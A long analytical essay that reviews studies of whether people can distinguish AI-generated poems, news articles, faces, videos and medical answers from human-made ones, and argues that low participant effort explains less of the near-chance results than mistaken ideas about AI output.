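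For comparison, they followed Turing's paper and had 37 interrogators try to tell a woman from a man pretending to be one. Only 16 (43%) succeeded, which is not significantly different from guessing. Yet these interrogators took a median of 24 minutes, twice as long as those questioning GPT-4-Turbo. Both groups came from the same university and played under the same supervision, so a score near 50% in a Turing test can come from people trying hard at a difficult task, not only from careless ones.

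Rahimov and colleagues tested rewards together with several other changes. In their simple version, Mechanical Turk workers chatted with a single partner for two minutes for a flat $0.50. In the enhanced version, they compared a human and an AI for five minutes, had to pass a quiz, and could earn another $0.50 for a correct verdict. The human witness earned the same bonus if the interrogator was right, which gave the witness a reason to avoid dull answers. Accuracy against an AI with a human-like persona was 44% (18 of 41) in the simple version and 71% (22 of 31) in the enhanced one. Any of the changes could have caused the improvement. The AI was also a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the Llama that Jones and Bergen tested.

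Two newer tests required different amounts of effort from participants. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finland, although interrogators had to ask at least three questions and write down a reason for their choice after each one. That should discourage careless responses, but only 36 of the 66 people who registered finished, and the reward was a raffle for gift cards. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group discussions with several humans and AI agents identified them with 72% accuracy. Message length looks like an easy clue, since the agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', but people probably relied on other clues too, because they did about equally well against models whose messages differed greatly in length.

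None of these studies changed only the reward while using a model as convincing as GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen leave incentives, practice with feedback and expert interrogators to future work. An experiment on incentives could distinguish the two versions of the objection. If a bonus only stopped people from guessing, ELIZA's win rate would fall and GPT-4.5's would rise above 73%. If it made them question the witnesses harder, both win rates should fall.

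## ChatGPT's poems and famous poets' poems

Readers in the best-known study of AI poetry did worse than chance at telling AI poems from human ones. This is more surprising than a similar result in a Turing test would be, because the readers had the whole text in view, while interrogators have to draw out the evidence with their own questions. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry...*, compared poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Several news stories, including Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, reported that readers couldn't tell the difference and even preferred the AI's verse. The model dates from 2022 and was already outdated when the study appeared, so the result is weak evidence of how well current AI writes.

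*People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* (Hedrih, 2025) describes Porter and Machery's first experiment, for which they recruited 1,634 Americans on Prolific, with a median age of 37. Each participant read ten poems in random order, five by one poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style, and judged whether a person or AI wrote each one. The researchers avoided the poets' most popular works and used the first five poems ChatGPT produced, without selecting the best. Of the 16,340 judgments, 46.6% were correct. The five poems least often judged to be human work were all by real poets.

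In the second experiment, 696 other Prolific workers rated ten poems, five by human poets and five by an AI, on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. The researchers told one group that human poets had written all the poems, told another that an AI had, and told the third nothing about who wrote them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which reanalysed the data, reports that the 230 people in the third group gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 for overall quality and the human poems 4.18. They also guessed who wrote each poem after rating it, and 47.3% of their guesses were correct. People told that the poems were by human poets gave ratings 0.81 points higher than people told that they were by an AI.

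Each participant in the second experiment had to give 140 ratings, and the tedium may have led some to answer carelessly. But random ratings would have reduced the measured preference for the AI poems, not created it. If 20% of the ratings were random, the measured gap of 1.12 points implies a gap of about 1.4 among attentive readers.

### Why guessing cannot produce a score below chance

Porter and Machery acknowledge that participants in the first experiment were "at least in part answering randomly". The poet Jen Benka quotes this phrase against them in Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death*. But random answers would have raised the score towards 50%. If 20% of the answers were random, the rest were about 45.8% correct. If half were random, the rest were 43.2% correct.

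Other ways of answering that ignore the poems' content can't explain the result either. Half of each participant's poems came from ChatGPT, in random order, so someone who called every poem human, or alternated between the two answers, would also score 50% on average. Bad luck is unlikely too, because a score this far from 50% would occur by chance less than one time in 100, even if each person's ten answers carried only as much information as one.

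Something in the poems must therefore have misled some readers, though not necessarily many. Suppose some readers assume that the easier poems are human, and are right only 10% of the time because ChatGPT's poems are usually easier. If everyone else guesses, these readers need to give only 8.5% of the answers to lower the overall score to 46.6%. If everyone else scores 60%, they need to give 27%.

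The same score could arise if all readers leaned slightly the wrong way. The spread of individual scores would help distinguish these cases. About 1% of people who guess get at most one of ten poems right. If a small group relied wholly on the misleading cue, as in the 8.5% example, about 7% of all readers would score that low. Porter and Machery's data are public, so anyone could check this.

### Easy poems and difficult poems

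Porter and Machery think readers judged who wrote a poem by how easy it was to understand. ChatGPT's poems state their theme or mood plainly, and readers with little experience of poetry liked that. These readers also expected AI poetry to be bad, so they took their enjoyment as a sign of a human author. When a famous poet's poem confused them, they attributed it to AI.

In their explanations, participants used phrases like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. The poem they most often mistook for AI was T.S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript". One participant wrote that it "DIDNT MAKE SENSE TO ME OR COME FROM SOMEONE THAT HAS FEELINGS". The poem is only nine lines long, so a reader could easily finish it and still be puzzled.

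These remarks make up only about 3% of the 5,238 optional explanations. The ratings from the second experiment are better evidence because they cover everyone in the group that had no label. Chen and colleagues found that readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it for quality. This estimate compares ratings by the same reader and allows for how human each poem seemed to readers in general.

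The link between liking a poem and calling it human is more than strong enough to account for the readers' mistakes. Readers rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher. At 11.5 percentage points per rating point, that would make them call the AI poems human about 13 percentage points more often than the poets' poems. The actual difference was 6 points (61% against 55%). Without the effect of liking, readers might have called the AI poems human about 7 points less often than the poets' poems, for an accuracy of roughly 53%. They may have noticed some real signs of AI authorship but been swayed more by their enjoyment of the poems.

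That estimate is rough because it assumes that liking a poem leads people to think a person wrote it. Thinking a person wrote it could also lead them to like it. The experiment with labels showed that people like a poem more when they believe its author is human, and readers may have had a suspicion about the author before they rated the poem.

### A simple rule that sorts the poems

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects that the poems are easy to tell apart. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), he proposes attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. This rule correctly classifies about 88% of the AI poems and 88% of the human ones. Five of the six human poems it misclassifies are Shakespeare's sonnets. Davis left out one "Chaucer" imitation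 because ChatGPT had copied the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*.

Davis wrote the rule after looking at the poems, so it was bound to fit them well. He also applied it to an anthology of 702 poems, where it was 85% accurate, but that test measures only how often the rule mistakes a human's poem for ChatGPT's. He expects readers would score very high if they first saw five labelled examples of each kind, though he did not test this.

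Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation of why readers preferred the AI poems, and says that liking a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable, but he objects to the word "indistinguishable". He thanks the two researchers for their feedback on his critique, though they don't appear to have published a reply. Porter did make a related point to *New Scientist*, repeated in Smithsonian magazine, that Dickinson sometimes breaks her rhyme scheme on purpose and the AI imitations of her never did.

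Davis's rule also helps in judging whether carelessness caused the errors about authorship. Anyone can see four-line stanzas at a glance and check the rhymes in a few seconds. A lazy reader who knew how ChatGPT 3.5 wrote would have scored close to 88%, while a reader who believed that neat rhymes require a human poet would have applied the rule backwards and scored about 12%. Readers mainly lacked a correct idea of what AI poetry looked like, and reading more carefully would not necessarily have given them one.

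### Hurry, inexperience or taste

The Luddite, a blog critical of the AI industry, blames the working conditions instead. It argues that Prolific workers scan each poem and go by whether they understood it, because they earn more per hour if they finish sooner. They like the poems they understand and assume that machines are bad at writing such poems. On this account, the readers were satisficing, or settling for a judgment that seemed good enough. Porter and Machery themselves say that non-expert readers may not have time for in-depth analysis.

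Hurry probably contributed, but people also use the shortcut when they aren't being paid. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 volunteers, mostly readers of one blog, judged whether people or AI had made each of 50 pictures. Participants were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how they judged pictures in general and how others judged that picture. The effect was about equally strong for AI-made and human-made favourites. It was also as strong among people who said they looked for small errors, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers, as among people who said they judged good art as human.

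The poetry readers were inexperienced. About 90% read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were not at all familiar with the poet whose work they had to judge. Porter and Machery found that the more experienced readers were not measurably more accurate. This is only weak evidence against inexperience as the cause, because few participants had much experience. Also, a reader can know Dickinson's work well without knowing how ChatGPT imitates her.

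Taste explains the preference for ChatGPT's poems better than carelessness does. Davis recalls an experiment, published by the critic I.A. Richards in 1929, in which students wrote criticisms of thirteen poems without knowing who wrote them. They praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes and a sentimental ballad, and several scorned poems by Donne, D.H. Lawrence and Hopkins. The students had to explain their opinions in writing, so they could not rush through as respondents can when they only click on answers.

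*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2015 study by Lamb and colleagues that found a similar reversal and, like Richards's experiment, involved no AI. Non-expert judges recruited online rated 90 poems: 30 from *Poetry*, a leading magazine; 30 from lesser magazines; and 30 from an amateur forum where they had received no praise. The judges tended to rate the amateur poems highest and those from *Poetry* lowest. The correlation between their quality ratings and the venue's standing was −0.33, whereas random ratings would have produced a correlation near zero. The judges also tended to rate the poems from better venues as more novel, so they evidently noticed a difference and didn't like it.

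Several experiments could distinguish between the three explanations for how readers responded to ChatGPT's poems. The table shows the results one would expect if each explanation alone accounted for the responses.

| Change to the study | Readers were in a hurry | Readers lacked experience | Readers like simple poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a bonus for naming the right author | Accuracy rises | Little change | Preference stays |
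| Show labelled examples first | Little change | Accuracy rises | Preference stays |
| Ask for a second, slower reading | Difficult poems gain in the ratings | Little change without guidance | Preference stays |
| Include poems by popular poets such as Robert Frost | Human poems do better | Human poems do better | Human poems do better |

The last row, which Davis suggests, would show whether difficulty is the problem, but not why readers dislike it. Comparing experts with crowdworkers also leaves some doubt about the cause, because the two groups may differ in taste, knowledge and effort at once.

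Reading times would be the easiest evidence to collect. If fast readers mistook difficult poems for AI writing much more often than slow readers did, hurrying would be a more likely cause of the mistakes. Prolific workers can be patient with poetry when a study is designed for it. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), they earned £9.50 for interpreting three poems in about an hour, and the researchers excluded only 5 of 405 for finishing a poem too quickly.

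### Later poems and better-read judges

Readers with a literary education have not been clearly better at spotting AI poems. For *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry, then tested 50 humanities students and graduates. Each judged three of its poems and three by established poets. They judged 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems to be human-written. GPT-4 had failed to learn consistent rhyme and metre and wrote free verse, so a rule like Davis's would not have helped them.

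Tohar and colleagues' sample is too small to establish their claim that the two kinds of poem are indistinguishable. Average accuracy was 51%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 57%, so their readers could have had a modest ability to recognise AI poems, or been wrong as often as Porter and Machery's readers.

In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people with knowledge of English poetry were right in 143 of 320 judgments, or 44.7%. This is another score below 50%, but the difference from chance falls just short of statistical significance, even if all the judgments are independent. Three-quarters of the poems came from AI, so a reader who called every poem AI would have scored 75% without any skill.

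Using expert judges does change the result when the question is which text is better. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers trained in graduate creative-writing (MFA) programmes to imitate the style of 50 famous authors in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from a prompt with instructions and examples. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on an author's complete works. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated Prolific workers compared human and AI excerpts in shuffled order without knowing which was which.

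The table gives the AI's win rate for writing quality and the level of agreement among readers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The win rates for prompted AI are approximate conversions of the published odds ratios.

| | MFA-trained readers | Prolific readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, win rate | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI, win rate | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement on prompted AI | 0.41 | 0.08 |
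| Agreement on fine-tuned AI | 0.67 | 0.12 |

General readers therefore still preferred AI writing when it came from models newer than ChatGPT 3.5. Experts rejected writing from the prompted AI but accepted it from the fine-tuned one.

Random answering can't explain the Prolific readers' preference for the prompted AI, although it might explain their low agreement. If they shared the experts' opinions but some clicked without reading, about 56% of their answers would have to be random to reduce agreement from 0.41 to 0.08. The prompted AI's win rate would then be about 40%. It was 57%, and random answers wouldn't push it past 50%. The readers also probably didn't all rely on one strong cue, because they would then have agreed with each other much more often. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement because general readers' tastes vary.

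*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) supports the idea that experts and non-experts want different things from a text. It modelled the preferences of 101 critics, students and lay readers across 1,471 stories. One cluster of readers, mostly non-experts, favoured readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, put more weight on how a story develops its themes.

The experts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study may also have rejected the prompted AI's writing because they favoured work by people with similar training. They had written the human excerpts themselves, though none of them judged their own. They were also more likely to reject excerpts that Pangram, an AI detector, rated as more likely to be machine-written, and clichés explained part of that link. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which the experts chose over their peers'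 writing more often than not.

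## Telling AI articles and AI faces from real ones

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot tell machine-written news from human-written news, even though news should be easier to judge than poems, since most people have read thousands of articles. They asked people on a website to judge fragments of news, nearly all of which came from six language models. The newest of these, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Participants rated each fragment on two sliders, one from "machine" to "human" for who wrote it and one from "fake" to "legitimate" for whether the news was real. The average rating for every model was close to the middle of the first slider. Ratings of human and machine texts differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant.

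The published counts are inconsistent. Loth and colleagues report 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, an average of 2.2 each, but also say that everyone judged between 5 and 87 fragments, with a median of 12. If 1,054 people had each judged at least five, there would be at least 5,270 judgments, and a median of 12 raises that minimum to nearly 9,000. The stated minimum and median are possible with 2,318 judgments only if about 270 people or fewer made them. The statistics for the comparison between models also imply 2,355 judgments of machine text alone, more than the stated total for all texts.

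The comparison between human and machine texts is weaker than the total suggests, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If participants saw them in that proportion, only about 46 judgments were of human texts. The d of 0.04 fits the reported test statistic only if the two groups were similar in size. With groups this unequal, the same statistic implies a d of about 0.13, with a margin of error of about 0.29. If the human texts had the higher ratings, the true difference could be as large as 0.42. A reader who noticed that much difference could pick the human text out of a pair about 62% of the time.

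Loth and colleagues report no attention checks or exclusions, although their site recorded response times. Careless answers may therefore have contributed to the null result, and the study had no easy comparison to show how much.

Participants in the study showed signs of fatigue. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". This pattern is plausible, and it is a reason for caution in any study that asks one person for a hundred judgments. But the evidence comes from very few people. If all 1,054 participants judged at least one fragment, at most 43 could have judged 30.

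People who said they knew more about fake news also judged authorship more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). This may not reflect skill, because when 98% of the texts come from machines, a suspicious person who usually answers "machine" will be accurate even if they can't tell the difference.

### Five readers who could tell

A much smaller study, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), gives better evidence on skill. Freelancers earned about $2 per article to read whole articles of up to roughly 1,000 words and judge whether a person or an AI wrote them. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. For each article, the freelancers also rated their confidence, highlighted the clues and wrote a paragraph of explanation.

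Five readers, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, judged 300 articles in five sets of 60, and their majority vote was wrong about one article. Four non-experts judged only the first set. The table gives the average for individual readers.

| Readers and source of the AI articles | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Errors by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, GPT-4o | 57% | 52% | Not reported |
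| Experts, GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 0 of 60 |
| Experts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 0 of 60 |
| Experts, GPT-4o with paraphrasing | 95% | 4% | 0 of 60 |
| Experts, o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 1 of 60 |
| Experts, o1-pro told to avoid known AI habits | 74% | 7% | 0 of 60 |

The experts in the study by Russell and colleagues had to pass a demanding test, although its title suggests that frequent use of ChatGPT for writing makes people good at spotting AI articles. The researchers began with five readers, and only one, who edited AI text every day, did well. They then recruited ten more people who had a background in writing or editing and often worked with AI text. Each started with five articles that had fooled at least three of the original readers. Those who got at least four right went on to the rest of the set, and those who reached 90% joined the panel. Only four of the ten did. Someone who guessed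 would pass the first stage about one time in five but almost never the second, so these four did have a skill, which their background made more likely but did not guarantee.

The other 240 articles are a fairer measure because the first 60 served as the entrance test. The majority vote's only error was among those 240, on which the five experts were individually right about 90% of the time.

These results show that the articles contained enough evidence to tell whether a person or an AI wrote them. A panel scoring 50% on such articles was not necessarily careless, because a reader also has to know which evidence matters. The non-experts had to explain their verdicts just as the experts did, a requirement that Russell and colleagues adopted partly because Mechanical Turk workers in an earlier study had "read" long texts in seconds. Yet the non-experts were right only 52.5% of the time. For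 random answering to explain the whole gap between them and the experts, about 94% of their verdicts would have had to be random guesses, each followed by an invented justification.

The explanations suggest a simpler cause, which is that non-experts looked for the wrong signs. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while experts looked for the particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts also thought correct grammar was a sign of a human author, though human writers make more mistakes. They attributed neutral prose to AI, which is unreliable for news articles. The study had only four non-experts, so it can't show how many ordinary readers share these beliefs.

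A skilled and diligent reader can still score at chance, as one of the experts did. This expert judged all 60 articles in the Claude set correctly, but treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. The o1-pro articles contained more of both, and the expert identified 17% of them as AI-written. In the last set, the expert identified none of the AI articles and scored 48% overall. Someone who saw only that score might reasonably suspect random clicking. Some interrogators made a similar mistake when they took GPT-4.5's slang as a sign that it was human.

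### Learning from feedback

If readers fail because they have the wrong idea of AI writing, telling them when they are wrong should help. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 254 native Czech speakers, mostly students and volunteers from a university's participant pool. Each participant saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, one passage was by a person and the other by GPT-4o, and both continued the same text. Half the participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right.

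The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time and the group without it 55.4%. Accuracy rose over the session in the feedback group but not in the other group. The 65.1% includes the early pairs, before participants had learned much.

Both groups had passed the same attention checks. After three additional pairs, participants had to choose which of four topics the passages were about, and the researchers excluded 33 of the original 291 people for a wrong answer. Feedback may also have made people try harder, because a visible score can make a task feel like a game. But a constant increase in effort would not explain why they kept improving, and slower answers did not tend to be more accurate in either group.

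Participants who got no feedback tended to assume that the easier text was the human one, as the readers of ChatGPT's poems did. Their odds of being right were 7.9 times as high when the human text was the easier of the pair as when the AI text was. In the feedback group the ratio was 3.4, so feedback seems to have weakened the habit without ending it. Several people in the no-feedback group were consistently wrong, and that group's most confident answers were right less than half the time.

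How often people used AI made no measurable difference to accuracy in either group. This fits Russell and colleagues' entrance test, which most of the experienced candidates failed.

Earlier attempts to train readers had achieved less. Elizabeth Clark and colleagues found in 2021 that untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's writing from human writing, and that training raised accuracy only to about 55%. This account of their results comes from a summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being AI-written. Milička and colleagues note that Clark's readers received their instructions or examples before the test began. Readers who misunderstand training given this way have no chance to find out.

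### Why published results range from 28% to 100%

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested whether people can recognise AI-made text, images or voices. Average accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 language instructors judging translations into Arabic, to 100%, for two poetry experts. Seventeen studies concluded that people could not reliably recognise AI-made content, six concluded that they could, and the other seven drew no clear conclusion. Ramos concludes that people generally do no better than chance.

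That summary is probably too pessimistic, because Ramos calculated the confidence intervals using the number of judges as the sample size, however many items each one judged. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, the interval is so wide that it includes 50%, so under this method the study does not count as evidence of ability. Using the number of judgments instead would make the intervals too narrow, since answers by the same person are not independent. A sound analysis would need the data for each judge, which most of the studies did not publish.

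A count of studies also combines results that answer different questions. In a study of 21 women who chatted with a partner, accuracy was 85% when the researchers warned them that the partner might be an AI and 52% when they did not. Participants who had no reason to wonder whether their partner was an AI may have given the conversation their full attention. Ramos's table lists the type of content, the participants and the results, but not pay or attention checks, so it cannot show whether studies with more careful participants found higher accuracy.

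### Faces and missed attention checks

Faces are convenient for studying attention because each one takes a participant only a second or two, which leaves room for many trials and a dozen checks that look like the real task. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025) did this with Prolific workers in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*. Participants saw a real face and an AI face side by side for 1.5 seconds and then chose which was real. They also took tests of other skills. The attention checks were very easy versions of the same kinds of questions, for instance with cartoons in place of human faces.

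They wanted to know why some people are better at this than others. Their main candidate explanation was object recognition ability, the skill of telling apart things that look alike, which they measured with invented objects. In the first study they compared it with face recognition ability, and in the second with general intelligence. They estimated these skills from the test scores, using a statistical model that allows for measurement error.

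Chow and colleagues had planned to run the analysis with and without the people who failed checks. They then realised that excluding those people would also shrink the sample, which would make any difference in the results hard to interpret. So they kept recruiting until 250 people had passed every check, and compared them with the first 250 to take part. Their supplement gives both sets of results. The weights in the table show how strongly each ability predicts skill at spotting AI faces when the model accounts for the other ability.

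| | First 250 people | 250 people with no missed check |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: variance in skill explained | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Weight of object recognition | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Weight of face recognition | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Study 2: variance in skill explained | 13.6% | 15.7% |
| Weight of object recognition | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Weight of general intelligence | 0.08 | −0.01 |

In the first study, the unscreened and screened samples had 218 people in common. Replacing the other 32 raised the explained variance from .088 to .234 and changed the conclusion. Object recognition and face recognition seemed to matter about equally in the unscreened sample, but only object recognition seemed to matter in the screened one, and this became the study's main finding.

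There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Of the 32 people, 22 had missed only one of 12 checks, which an honest participant could do. The two abilities are also strongly correlated, at about 0.7 and 0.8 in the two samples, so it is hard to separate their contributions in the model, and a few people can shift the weights a lot. The supplement doesn't test whether replacing 32 people at random could have had a similar effect.

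In the second study, replacing 35 people raised the explained variance only from 13.6% to 15.7%. The main article reports 18.5% for the screened sample. This may be the fairer figure to compare with the unscreened sample's 13.6%, because the models behind those two figures have the same number of degrees of freedom, while the model behind the 15.7% has more. Even then, the increase is much smaller than in the first study.

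The supplement also suggests that carelessness affected the object recognition tests more than the AI face test. Results on different parts of the face test were about as consistent in the first sample as in the second, but the object recognition tests were noticeably worse measures in the unscreened sample. Participants took the face test first, so those who lost interest may have done so afterwards. Carelessness may therefore have hidden a link between the two skills by making the measurement of object recognition worse, while the face scores remained usable.

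All of this concerns differences between people. Average accuracy can't have changed much. Participants with no missed checks in the second study were right 64.6% of the time. If the 35 people who were replaced had guessed on every pair, the average for the first 250 would still have been about 62.6%.

### A glance, a long look and a news feed

Time made more difference to the average. Chow and colleagues gave 51 other people the same test with no time limit, and they were right 73% of the time. The researchers roughly estimate that this group took only about half a second longer per pair than the first. The pairs that were hard at a glance were also hard with unlimited time. Looking longer evidently helped, but it didn't make everyone good at the task.

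GPT-4o chose the real face in 56 of the 60 pairs, so the pictures contained more evidence than people used. The 10% of human participants with the best object recognition scored 66.8% on average, compared with 55.8% for the bottom 10%. When 100 people repeated the test a week later, their two scores correlated at 0.70, which random guessing could not produce. In Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026), Gauthier calls the message that people can't tell AI images from real ones "misleading", because some people do very well and others cannot do it at all.

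The faces came from StyleGAN, an older image generator, and the researchers chose pairs that separated good judges from poor ones, so the average accuracy is weak evidence of how well people detect AI faces in general. Gauthier (2026) reports in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* that object recognition ability also predicted accuracy in a test that compared ChatGPT-4o faces with poor-quality webcam photographs.

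*As Good as a Coin Toss*, a larger study, deliberately imitated the conditions in which people pay little attention. Its 1,276 participants judged images, video and audio in surveys designed to resemble a news feed. They were right 51.2% of the time overall and 46.6% of the time for pictures of human faces. They recognised 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those with AI-made content, so they mostly assumed the items were real.

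The researchers chose this design because tests that show two items side by side, or allow unlimited time, give people help that they don't have online. This makes sense for measuring how often someone scrolling through a feed will be fooled, since low effort is part of what is being measured and removing it would make the answer less realistic. But the result can't also show that people are unable to identify AI-made media when they try. The study draws this stronger conclusion when it describes human perception as inadequate for the task.

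Random answers cannot explain scores reliably below 50% for either faces or poems. *AI Hyperrealism*, a 2023 study, found that people judged White AI faces to be human more often than photographs of real White people. The researchers excluded 18 people from the first experiment and 37 from the second for making more than one error on catch trials, and 54 from the second for failing a final attention check. The remaining participants noticed real differences between the faces but misinterpreted them. A machine-learning model using the same attributes classified the faces accurately.

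Training helps with faces too. Gray (2025), *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested super-recognisers (people with exceptional face recognition skills) and typical participants. Super-recognisers initially caught only 41% of the AI faces and typical participants about 30%, according to Live Science's *Do you think you can tell an AI-generated face*, so both groups called most AI faces real. Five minutes of instruction on flaws such as odd skin texture and hairlines raised detection substantially.

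Accuracy also varies with the material. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study in which 50,444 people classified photographs, including group scenes, and were right about 75% of the time. *Human Detection of AI-Generated Faces and Voices is Not Domain-General* reports 65% accuracy for faces and 54% for voices, and finds no sign that people who did well on one also did well on the other. If general carelessness were the main cause of low scores, the same people should have scored low on both.

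### Paying people to get it right

Rewarding accuracy tests more directly whether people could do better if they tried. Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, showed 210 Prolific workers 16 short videos and asked which were deepfakes, or videos altered by AI. They told everyone that each video had an even chance of being fake. One group could earn a £3 bonus on top of the £2.50 fee, a second read a warning about the dangers of deepfakes, and a control group had neither.

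On average, the control group identified 9.11 of the 16 videos correctly, the group with the warning 9.34 and the group with the bonus 9.24. The gain from the bonus was less than one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval, based on the spread of scores, from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about five. The study therefore rules out a large effect of this bonus but not a modest one. The sensitivity analysis in Köbis and colleagues' supplement similarly shows that the study could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more.

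Köbis and colleagues conclude that people lacked the ability, not the motivation. They have good evidence that these participants were attentive. Participants answered a question about each video's content after watching it, and got 94.2% of them right. More than three-quarters also rated their motivation at six or seven out of seven, with no significant difference between the groups.

For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about careless participants. As Köbis and colleagues acknowledge, a bonus cannot do much for people who are already trying. The incentive was also weak because the bonus depended on one randomly chosen video, so each additional correct answer was worth an average of 19 pence.

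The participants' main error was judging fake videos to be authentic. They called 67.4% of the videos authentic, though they knew that only about half were, and 14 people called every video authentic. Those 14 may have been careless or may have seen nothing suspicious. This bias was about as strong in the group with the bonus.

Paying people for accuracy hasn't made AI text easy to identify either. In a 2021 study by Köbis and Mossink, paid participants still had difficulty, especially when a person had picked out the best of the AI's work, according to *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026). Participants also overestimated their own ability when nothing depended on the estimate, but Köbis and colleagues report that this overconfidence disappeared when an accurate estimate earned money. Payment evidently made people estimate their ability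 more carefully, but it didn't enable them to recognize AI writing.

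## Medical and psychological advice: preference for chatbot answers

When judges compare a chatbot's reply to a patient with a doctor's, low effort by either the judges or the doctor can affect the result. The judges may skim, but the doctor may also have rushed the reply, which will then lose even if every judge reads carefully.

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak et al., 2023), the best-known study of this kind, took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators verify their credentials. Each question already had a doctor's answer, and the researchers got a second one from ChatGPT 3.5 within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Three health professionals judged each pair without knowing which answer was which. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgments. By their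 average ratings, 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers were good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors'.

Random clicking by the judges would only have reduced that lead. The judges were five of the study's coauthors, so they had good reason to read carefully, though Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that their role could have biased them. Low effort is easier to find among the people who wrote the answers.

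### Doctors who answered for free

The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. Collins (2024) downloaded the data and quoted some of the doctors' shortest answers in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*. One doctor answered a question about arm pain when sneezing with "The answer simply is no.." Another told someone from a family of anti-vaxxers to see a general practitioner, who would "sort you out bro".

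Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, had eleven research assistants code 65 of the exchanges. The assistants did not know that a chatbot had written any of the answers. They rated how hurried each answer seemed on a scale from 1 to 3, and the doctors averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11. Some of that difference may reflect length, since short answers tend to look hurried. Brief replies are also reasonable from doctors helping strangers for free, but as Ruben and colleagues point out, the same doctors probably write differently to their own patients.

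Ayers and colleagues found that longer human answers did better. ChatGPT won 71.4% of judgments against doctors' answers of above-median length, and 62.0% against the longest quarter. The lengths still weren't equal, because the longest quarter included answers as short as about 62 words, and the published figures imply that it averaged at most about 175, below ChatGPT's average. The check also can't isolate the effect of length, because a doctor who writes 150 words has probably thought more about the question than one who writes ten.

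Researchers still use forum replies as the human baseline. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, doctors' replies on Reddit received more negative ratings than answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten categories. ChatGPT 3.5 could already beat such replies in 2022, so this result provides little evidence of how the newer models would do against a doctor with time to think.

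### Human writers who had time and a reason to try

The drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany provides a much stronger baseline. It answers questions from health professionals, mostly about particular patients. Its doctors and pharmacists draft each answer, and a senior physician approves it. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared 70 of these answers with ChatGPT 3.5's on the five-point quality scale used by Ayers and colleagues. All three evaluators rated the centre's answers higher and preferred them overall. The least experienced evaluator gave the centre's answers a median of 5 and ChatGPT's a median of 2.

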